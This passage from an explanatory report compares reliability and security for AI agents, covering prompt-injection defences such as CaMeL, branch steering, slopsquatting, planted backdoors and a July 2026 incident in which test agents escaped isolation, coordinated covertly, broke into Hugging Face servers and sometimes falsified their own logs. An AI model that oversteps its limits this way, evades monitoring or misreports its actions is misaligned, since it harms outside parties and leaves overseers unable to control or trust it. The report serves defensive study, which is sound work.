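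Garby and colleagues explain that the separation does so well on this test because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan to summarise recent payments doesn't include sending money. The separation should stop all 97 of these attacks, but two got through. In both, the task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a plan that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the file's author could use every tool.

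A real attacker would look for the 1% of attacks that the separation misses, so the policies are more valuable than they appear in the table. One drawback is that some tasks can't be done under a strict policy. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and account number are in an outside file, a policy that forbids payments based on outside information has to block it.

The separation can reduce task completion even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns work to others. With no policies set, it reduced the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. On a different benchmark, adapted from AgentDojo, the average attack success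 rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

Most of that gain came from older models. Attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded in this test, even without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL showed a drawback but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might well succeed against it. That possibility is the main argument for CaMeL now that models have become more resistant, because a plan without a "pay a new card" step lacks that step whatever attack is tried, while a low attack success rate reflects only the attacks tested. *ToolFence* also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool commands.

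### Gaps and repairs

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend from one agent to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. The coordinating agent then inserted the summary into a written request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same thing could happen if the airline's email-reading agent passed a summary to its payment agent. No attack in the test succeeded once the agents sent instructions and data to each other through separate channels.

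Nikolaou and colleagues criticise CaMeL's policies for checking one tool call at a time. Such a policy can't naturally require that every claim the agent opens is eventually closed. Their extension, CaMeLoT, models every path the plan could take and checks rules about the order of steps before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. The airline could require an identity check before every refund. That rule would also catch plans that omit the check by mistake, so CaMeLoT helps against error as well as attack. It may reject some safe plans because it treats loops in a simplified way.

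Garby and colleagues found problems in how CaMeL tracks labels. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, the interpreter labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, although its value reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop outside the tracked part of the system, and repeated runs could leak a secret one bit at a time. These gaps are probably more serious when the attacker can influence the trusted request, because an attacker who can only send email would seemingly need the privileged model to write a suitable program by accident.

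Their own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that the labels propagate correctly. It also lets the plan approve particular pieces of outside data before the agent has read any of them. With its policies on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models.

### Wrong actions within permitted flows

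Both of Randori's failures came from the same test. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent then does what the user asked. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, and CaMeL's designers placed it outside their threat model.

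This is the usual case for the airline, because customers' emails are supposed to decide which bookings the agent refunds. A thief who knows a passenger's name and booking reference can request a refund without any hidden instruction, and the plan above will process it. The money goes back to the original card, so the thief gains nothing, but the passenger may lose the chance to rebook.

Attackers can also influence which of the permitted steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan has to anticipate everything that might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices,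 so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one and the agent will click on it.

The researchers also tested redundancy as a defence. They compared the screenshot with the page's code, and they used a second model to confirm the first one's answer. To attack the first check, they designed a method that puts the false notice into the page's code. To attack the second, they designed one that alters the advertisement's pixels so that the first model's answer looks plausible to the second model. As with voting, several checks may offer little extra protection if the attacker can influence the input to all of them.

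A plan might waive a fee if a customer writes that the airline cancelled the flight, but the customer could be lying. The sample plan takes that fact from the airline's own records, so such a lie would not work.

CaMeL doesn't correct honest mistakes either. If the quarantined model reads 03/04 as 4 March, the labels are still correct and the misread date violates no policy. The sample plan compares 4 March with a booking for 3 April, finds no match, and denies an honest customer her refund.

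### Controls that serve both goals

NIST published ten principles for agents on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for. They say its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

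This separation is useful against both kinds of failure. The agent may try to pay $30,000 instead of $300 because it misplaced a decimal point or because a thief told it to. If separate software decides whether the payment is allowed, the reason doesn't matter. NIST applies the idea to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them. For example, a thief who can't issue refunds might get the airline's agent to issue one. NIST says that preventing this takes a combination of several of the ten tenets, and acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet them all.

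Li and colleagues explain why controls designed for employees may not be enough for agents. Companies often give staff more access than they need, because most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct and work fairly slowly. An agent can make thousands of mistakes, or carry out thousands of a thief's requests, before anyone notices.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. To guard against error, the airline should mainly restrict what the agent can change, for instance by removing its ability to delete bookings. Read access to every booking matters much less here, since an agent that looks up the wrong passenger usually does no lasting harm. Read access is also dangerous in an attack because a thief may want the data, so the airline should let the agent see only the bookings of the customer it is serving. Thakker points out that a hijacked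 agent can still misuse the access it legitimately has.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs or open files. To contain errors, it has to keep live data out of reach, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones. To contain attacks, it also has to block outgoing connections and keep passwords away from the agent. NVIDIA's red team repeatedly found agents without these protections. Even a strict sandbox doesn't stop misuse of permitted functions. Tallam and Miller give the example of an attacker sending data out through an agent that is allowed to send email.

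To guard against error, the airline can limit the size of each refund. A $1,000 limit would stop most misplaced decimal points, but not the fraudster who collected $300 fifty times in one night. A limit on the airline's daily total wouldn't stop him either. If the agent normally pays out $600,000 a day and the limit is 10% higher, his $15,000 fits within the $60,000 margin. To guard against attack, the airline needs limits for each card and customer, and a low limit on total refunds to new cards. These limits help protect the airline's money, but a thief could still use up the new-card total with false claims and block refunds to honest customers.

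Logs help engineers find out why an agent made a mistake. They should record the prompt, each tool call and its result, and the agent can write some of this record itself. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports a suggestion that agents save a text file of their outputs at each stage of a task. A hijacked agent could falsify this file, so logs for investigating attacks must come from separate software, and NIST's tenets require a record that the agent cannot alter. The agent also needs its own login, because shared credentials make it hard to establish who carried out an action, as NIST warned in an August 2026 post.

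Human approval is the hardest of these controls to use well. Reviewing 10,000 emails a day at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours a day. The Japanese technology site @IT reports NIST's warning that people who receive frequent approval requests start to accept them without reading them. As an alternative, NIST pointed to "flight plans", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and software stops the agent if it goes outside that range.

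US officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that a Customs and Border Protection official wanted a person always involved, while an Agriculture Department official doubted that his agency had the resources. Tallam and Miller propose matching the level of approval to the risk. At the airline, the agent might look up bookings without approval, ask for a light confirmation to change a customer's seat, and need full approval to send a refund to a new card.

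The reviewer also needs different information for each goal. The agent's explanation and confidence help the reviewer catch errors, but a hijacked agent may write a misleading explanation. To catch attacks, the reviewer should therefore see the original email, the booking record and the card that will receive the money.

### The defences compared

The table lists each defence's main effects and the assumption on which they depend.

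| Defence | Against error | Against attack | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with voting | Reduces scattered errors | Can make a strong attack more likely to succeed | Runs fail independently, and less than half the time |
| Output checks | Catch results that break a known rule | Help only if they test something the attacker can't supply | The records used for checking are correct |
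| Escalation by confidence | Sends doubtful cases to staff | Little, since an attacker can raise the stated confidence | Confidence is lower when the agent is wrong |
| Staged execution and undo | Allow correction before or after the action | Weak for stolen money, useless for leaked data | Someone notices in time, and the agent can't destroy the backups |
| Training to rank instructions | Little, though it may prevent forbidden exceptions | Stops many attacks, but not the best adaptive ones | New attacks resemble those in training |
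| Injection detectors | None | Stop known and unsophisticated attacks | The attack looks different from ordinary text |
| Rule of Two | Little | Breaks the combination that most data leaks need | Designers identify all untrusted content |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Little, unless they also check the plan for mistakes | Prevent outside text from adding steps | The request is trustworthy, and the labels and policies are correct |
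| Least privilege | Limits what the agent can damage | Limits what a hijacked agent can read, change or send | The operator knows what access each task needs |
| Sandboxes | Keep mistakes away from live systems | Limit outgoing connections and access to passwords | The permitted functions are not themselves enough to cause harm |
| Spending limits | Stop unusually large payments | Limit total losses if they cover each card and customer | The attacker can't spread the theft over many identities |
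| Logs | Show how a mistake happened | Show who did what, if the agent can't alter them | Someone reads them |
| Human approval | Catches errors that a reviewer can recognise | Stops harmful actions if the reviewer sees independent facts | Requests are few enough for careful review |

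## How reliability and security affect each other

There is a case for managing reliability and security together. An airline that pays $300 to the wrong person loses the same amount whether its agent misread a date or followed a thief's instructions. Many controls, such as limited access and sandboxes, help with both problems. A reliability failure can also cause a security failure, and vice versa.

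Equal harm is the weakest reason to plan for reliability and security together, because the losses don't stay equal. A customer who gets a wrong refund by accident rarely comes back for another, but a thief who has found a way to get one does. Shared controls are a better reason, although the airline has to set them differently for each goal. The causal link between the two goals is probably the best reason, because a team that works on only one can miss the cause of its own problems.

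Qi and colleagues say security is often a precondition for safety, by which they mean preventing harm to the outside world. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent harm if an attacker can get around the refusals. They want organisations to manage both goals but name each explicitly, because people who merge them tend to neglect one. As evidence, they note that Meta's report on its Llama 2 models uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This is weak evidence, because a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. Their medical device example is stronger. US manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity.

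### Invented package names

Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist, which is the best-measured case of an error that attackers can exploit. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names when writing code. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 code samples. They took package names from install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the package registries. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their names and open models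 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An attacker can put similar questions to the same models, note which package names they invent, and upload a malicious package under one of those names. When a model later suggests that name to a programmer who trusts it, the programmer installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*, and it doesn't require the attacker to contact the victim. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can upload a package, that neither registry reviews first-time uploads, and that querying the models at scale costs about $1,160.

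When an agent recommends a package that doesn't exist, the mistake is an ordinary reliability failure as long as nobody has registered the name. The install command returns an error, and the programmer looks for the right package. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds. Checking that the package exists no longer catches the mistake, because the attacker has created a package with that name.

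Consistent errors help attackers. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A recurring name is worth registering for an attacker because many programmers are likely to receive it. An operator may prefer consistent errors because they are easier to find and work around, but they are also easier for an attacker to find.

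### Package names in 2026

Churilov repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and each model answered each of nearly 40,000 prompts once. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names the models mentioned were invented. The rates in an earlier version of the study were higher, mainly because it counted some correct code as wrong.

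Churilov concludes that these models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is loose. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues asked the models about packages and did not use import statements. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, which would make their rates look too low.

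All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The registries block some of these names. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed. These figures don't show how many programmers installed the malware.

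Some smaller models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, reduced the rate to 11.5%. DoLa, which changes how a model chooses its words, raised it to 32.3%.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested a detector that first checks whether a package exists on PyPI and then judges it by its name and registry record. Half of the names it flagged were existing packages that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil". Programmers use the name PIL in their code for a popular image library, but the package to install is Pillow.

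An invented package name can also spread among agents without an attacker. The security company Aikido reports that the name react-codeshift appeared in a set of 47 instruction files a language model had generated for agents. The name seems to combine two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Agents were already trying to run the package when Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name in January 2026. If an attacker had registered it first, those agents might have run malicious code without any programmer seeing the name.

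The airline's agent doesn't install packages, but it could make a similar mistake by sending customers to a refund page at a web address it had invented. A fraudster who noticed could register the address and collect card details there.

### Customers who ask again

If an agent enforces a policy inconsistently, users can get around it by asking repeatedly. Suppose the airline doesn't refund its cheapest tickets, and the agent correctly refuses 90% of such requests, with its mistakes occurring at random. A customer who asks once has a 10% chance of an undeserved refund, while one who sends ten separate emails has a 65% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The customer needs no hidden instructions or technical knowledge to do this.

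In this case the reliability measure pass^k also measures security. The agent has a 35% chance of applying the rule correctly ten times in a row, which is also the chance that the persistent customer gets nothing.

Consistency protects the airline against customers who resend a refused email, but not against customers who discover and share a weak spot. A more consistent agent with the same accuracy might refuse every request except the 10% that mention a funeral. Anyone who learned about that exception could then use it every time.

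To stop customers from getting a different answer by asking again, ordinary software can store the first decision with the booking and return it unless the customer provides new evidence. This also treats honest customers more equally. But it would make a mistaken refusal permanent, so the airline would need to let customers appeal to its staff.

The benefit of asking again is an argument from arithmetic, not a measured result.

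### How attacks and defences reduce reliability

An attacker may want to disrupt the service instead of stealing from it. Qi and colleagues note that attackers can use injected text to tell a model to do pointless work or ignore its real task, and can design inputs that use as much time and energy as possible. The resulting delays would look like an ordinary fault to the airline's customers.

Attackers could also corrupt a method for improving reliability. Churilov describes a training method that teaches models to stop inventing package names, using the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training treats it as correct. About 1% of invented names were registered within six months, so this seems possible but uncommon so far.

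Defences can reduce reliability even when nobody attacks. Suppose 10 of the airline's 10,000 daily emails contain injected instructions. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails will raise about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. If the software blocks every flagged email, about 100 honest customers a day don't get their refunds. If it sends flagged emails to staff, only about one in twelve of the emails they review will be an attack. The catch rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the detector is worth using. These rates are illustrative, and an operator would have to measure them on its own mail.

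Lighter defences may reduce task completion less than CaMeL's policies did in the banking tests. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Qi and colleagues cited above) tested an agent based on Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model in 24 scenarios. The researchers then labelled everything the agent's tools returned as untrusted data and, as a stand-in for human approval, blocked high-risk actions. Violations fell from four scenarios to one, and the agent refused no legitimate requests before or after the change.

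This is weak evidence that the defences don't reduce reliability, because only nine of the scenarios target reliability. An agent that wrongly refused 28% of legitimate requests would refuse none of nine about one time in twenty. The count also covers only refusals by the agent, so it might miss a legitimate message that the software blocked.

Refusals can make a model look better on one measure and worse on another. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name (2.15%). It returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. However, the 31.5% doesn't measure how much security reduces reliability, because it includes empty answers and the model ran with minimal reasoning.

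### Conflicts between the goals

Retrying after a failure makes an agent more reliable, but it can also give an attacker more attempts. Suppose an injected instruction works 5% of the time, and the software reruns the agent up to three times if it doesn't finish a task. If the attacker can write an email that makes the task fail whenever the agent doesn't follow the instruction, that email gets up to four attempts and has an 18.5% chance of success. The tests of repeated attacks did not measure retries by the operator's own software. The airline can avoid most of this conflict by retrying only the tool call that timed out, with the same inputs, instead of running the model again.

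A model that follows instructions eagerly may also follow injected ones. If this were the main influence, the models that do best on honest tasks should do worst against injections. The benchmarks described earlier give conflicting results. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* reports a correlation of about 0.77 between reliability and resistance to injection across 13 models, which suggests the opposite. However, eight of those models had perfect reliability scores, so the correlation depends heavily on three models that each failed three of the 26 reliability scenarios. A more direct test would train versions of one model to follow instructions more or less eagerly, then measure each version's reliability and resistance to injection.

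Evidence of a trade-off is firmer for image classifiers. Qi and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which training classifiers to resist attacks reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. This doesn't show that the defences used for agents have the same effect.

Reliability and security also compete for human reviewers' time. At 30 seconds per request, one person can check 960 requests in eight hours. If the airline sends that person 100 false alarms, 300 refunds to new cards and the 1,000 refunds the agent is least confident about, the total is already 1,400 requests. Hurried reviewers will probably miss more attacks, and an attacker could add to the load by sending emails that set off the detector. NIST's warning about frequent approval requests makes this concern reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many attacks get through.

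Reliability and security can also conflict over what to publish, because describing an error helps other operators avoid it, while describing a weakness may help attackers. Qi and colleagues note that, for this reason, the US often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology.

Churilov's study provides a small test of the risk, because the list of names invented by all five models was public by mistake for about six months. In the main comparison, people registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 similar unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect, but the study was too small to detect a rise smaller than from about 1% to 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive copy had only 20 downloads.

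### Combined trustworthiness scores

Some researchers group both goals under trustworthiness. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) divides trustworthiness into safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness and robustness, and sorts the technical research into attacks, defences and evaluation. It has no separate category for ordinary mistakes, and even truthfulness comes up in connection with attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory. The survey is useful for finding research on attacks, but its title could mislead a reader who wants to know how often agents make mistakes.

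Qi, Li and colleagues profile agents on five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity. They count a wrongly refused request as a reliability failure, so an agent can't get a perfect profile by refusing everything. Their definition of robustness covers both attacks and accidental noise, but all 20 robustness scenarios in their main test target prompt injection, so a high robustness score on that test doesn't measure how the agent handles garbled data.

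They also calculate a combined failure score, in which more severe scenarios count for more and lower is better. Two of the 13 models have almost the same score:

| Property | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Robustness (prompt injection) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Social-ethical alignment | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Operational integrity | 1.00 | 0.93 |
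| Combined failure score | 0.407 | 0.418 |

Llama-3.1-70B passed every injection scenario and GPT-oss-20B failed eight of the 20. The combined scores don't show this difference because Llama failed more of the safety scenarios, which include requests to disclose confidential data under a plausible pretext.

The weights also make ordinary reliability count for very little. Reliability scenarios have a severity of 1 or 2, compared with 3 to 5 for injections. Given these severity ranges, an agent that failed all 26 reliability scenarios and passed everything else would have a combined failure score of at most 0.17, which is better than 12 of the 13 models. Qi, Li and colleagues use this score to show that their defences improved all 13 models, but the score could easily improve even if reliability fell.

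A simple average has the same problem. Suppose agent A handles 98% of honest refund requests correctly and resists 80% of attacks, while agent B handles 80% correctly and resists 98%. Both average 89%, but the airline would have to limit what A can do when an attack succeeds and make B better at ordinary refunds.

One reply is that an operator has to make a single decision about whether to deploy the agent. Qi, Li and colleagues reject a single score for all purposes, but they accept a weighted score for a particular deployment once the operator has chosen the weights. Costs seem the obvious weights. If an ordinary mistake costs $10 to correct, a successful attack costs $300, and the airline receives 10,000 honest requests and 10 attacks a day, A's failures cost $2,600 a day and B's cost $20,060.

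But the number of attacks can change. If word spreads that A is easy to fool and attacks rise to 1,000 a day, A will cost $62,000. B would cost only $26,000 even with that many attacks. A would have had the better weighted score based on the original 10 attacks, because that score doesn't account for how attackers respond to an agent's weaknesses.

The airline can decide without combining the two goals into one score by setting a separate threshold for each. It might require an agent to handle at least 97% of honest requests correctly and, under a stated threat model, to let no more than 5% of attacks succeed. Agent A would fail because too many attacks succeed, and agent B would fail because it makes too many ordinary mistakes.

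## Cases that do not fit the two categories

An airline that sets separate thresholds for reliability and security has to decide which threshold each failure counts against. This is easy for Monday's misread date and Tuesday's malicious PDF, but harder for some other failures. Researchers and officials have sorted failures by intent, by the direction of the harm, and by whether the agent was the source or the target of the incident, but these three tests sometimes give different results.

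### Three tests

Under the *intent test* of Lin and colleagues, a failure is a security problem if a malicious person deliberately exploited the system, and a safety problem otherwise. Safety problems then include bugs, design flaws and misaligned objectives, where a system pursues a goal its developers did not want. Misuse can fall into either category. If a patient relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, that is a safety problem, but if someone tricks the chatbot into writing malicious code, that is a security problem.

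The *direction test* sorts cases by which way the harm runs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from harming the system. Qi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but their definition of security requires a malicious outsider. Khlaaf's also covers harmful "conditions", so it doesn't strictly require an attacker.

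An incident often involves harm in both directions. When a thief's email manipulates an airline's agent, the harm is inward, and when the agent then cancels a passenger's booking, the harm is outward. Qi and colleagues describe this as a security failure that leads to a safety failure. The direction test therefore identifies what needs protecting at each step, but it doesn't always put an incident in one category. The category also depends on what counts as part of the system. If Replit's system was the agent alone, the database it deleted was part of the environment, and this was a safety failure. If the system was the whole app, the damage to the database stayed inside the system, and neither definition clearly applies.

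The *source test* comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The test distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from what the agencies call *control incidents*, in which an AI agent is the source. In a control incident, one or more agents have taken significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent acts on an injected instruction or a planted backdoor, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat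 it as the primary cause of a control incident.

The October practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A single wrong refund is probably too small to count as "significant", but the airline's agent still illustrates how the definition divides cases.

Lin and colleagues, Khlaaf, and Qi and colleagues all call the non-security side "safety", which is broader than reliability. For example, a system that discriminates against the same group every time is consistent but unsafe.

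### Four boundary cases

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to play a pirate who gives everyone free upgrades, just to see what happens, and the agent upgrades him. Qi and colleagues call such users a grey area. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that people provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. Under the intent test this is a safety failure, because the customer meant no harm. Under the direction test it is a security failure, because someone outside changed how the system behaved. Under the source test, the customer is not the operator, and he may not be an "adversarial source" either, which the agencies' definitions don't explain. If he isn't, the upgrade oddly counts as "uninstructed" even though he asked for it. The airline should probably count this case against its security threshold, since a thief could use the same words.

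A customer forwards an email chain containing a travel agent's note to a colleague: "Cancel everything for Friday." The airline's agent reads the note as an instruction and cancels the customer's flights. Under the intent test, this is a safety failure because nobody intended harm. Under the source test, the cancellation is uninstructed. Under Khlaaf's direction test, the failure fits both categories because the environment disrupted the agent and the agent then harmed the customer. The mechanism is the same as in prompt injection, and a design like CaMeL would stop it regardless of who wrote the note or why. But notes like this turn up by chance, at a rate the airline can estimate from its ordinary mail. It therefore makes sense to measure this failure as a reliability problem and fix it with a security defence.

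A customer might also persuade the agent to break its policy. He writes that his mother has died and that someone at the airport promised him a refund, and the agent grants it even though his ticket doesn't allow one. Under the intent test, this is a security failure if the story is false, because the customer committed fraud, and a reliability failure if it is true, because the agent only failed to apply the policy. The result of the source test also depends on whether the story is true, which the airline can't tell from the conversation.

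The direction test puts the persuasive customer under security whether or not the customer is lying. Qi and colleagues defend a similar view of jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the rule against giving them is worth protecting in itself, so an attacker's ability to break it is already a security failure, and that the harm is likely to grow as models become more powerful. By the same reasoning, the airline had a security failure because outside pressure got its agent to break its policy, even if the customer was honest. This classification is the most practical one for testing, because the airline can measure how often its agent gives in without finding out who is lying.

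Finally, suppose the supplier of the airline's model secretly trained it to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. All three tests classify this backdoor as a security problem, but only once someone has found it. Until then, the airline sees its agent approve strange refunds for no visible reason, which looks like an uninstructed action. An honest customer might also use the phrase by accident. Nobody would be attacking the airline then, but the intent test would still point to the person who planted the backdoor.

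| Case | Intent test | Direction test | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious customer | Safety | Security | Unclear |
| Instruction meant for someone else | Safety | Both, in Khlaaf's version | Uninstructed |
| Customer who talks the agent out of its policy | Depends on the customer's honesty | Security | Depends on the customer's honesty |
| Planted backdoor | Security | Security, then safety once the agent does harm | Instructed |

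### The Hugging Face incident

A capable agent that breaks its operator's rules when no attacker is involved is harder to classify than any of these. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these limits and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

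Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. Of the tens of thousands of agents running in the tests, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

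The problem began with tasks that the agents could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set, and some were impossible because of errors. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task in this group was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

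The agents also referred in their reasoning to the limits they were breaking. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to pursue its goal. Others called it unethical and took no part. One agent paused because its task did not cover attacks on outside systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

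Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but their account has limits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

### A reliability failure, an adversary, or something else

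There is a good case for calling this a reliability failure. No person directed the attack, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem. An impossible task is also an accidental fault, like a tool that times out. A reliable agent would have reported the problem and stopped. OpenAI now rewards its models during training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

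But the usual way of measuring reliability doesn't suit these agents well. Like attackers, they searched for weaknesses and tried again after failing, and they also shared what they found. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping its test environment. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside, but if 20,000 run independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one escapes, and it can then tell the others how.

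This suggests a second view, in which the incident was a security failure and the agents were the adversary. Lin and colleagues describe an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, achieve unauthorised objectives or disrupt operations. Their examples are people, criminal organisations and states, but "unauthorised objectives" describes these agents well. Agents even tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. In line with this view, the October practices advise operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

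Hugging Face treated the incident as a security breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had to get the intruder out of its systems regardless of intent.

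For OpenAI, however, the agents were an unusual adversary, because it had trained them, set their tasks and could read their reasoning. In later tests, OpenAI found that giving the agents the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running on the original tests. These are OpenAI's own figures, from experiments after the event, but an operator could not use either remedy against an outside attacker.

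OpenAI treated the incident purely as a security problem, and the outcome is the strongest evidence against doing so. In late May, a team had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Agents then caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The repairs were sensible, but by OpenAI's account the people leading the response did not understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. The repairs closed particular openings without changing what led agents to look for them, and by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate and to reach the internet.

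OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Similarly, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% rate is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

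A third category seems justified for agents that actively work around their operator's limits. The operator has to find out why the agent did it, as after a reliability failure, and also design defences as if the agent were an attacker.

### The January request and the Princeton reply

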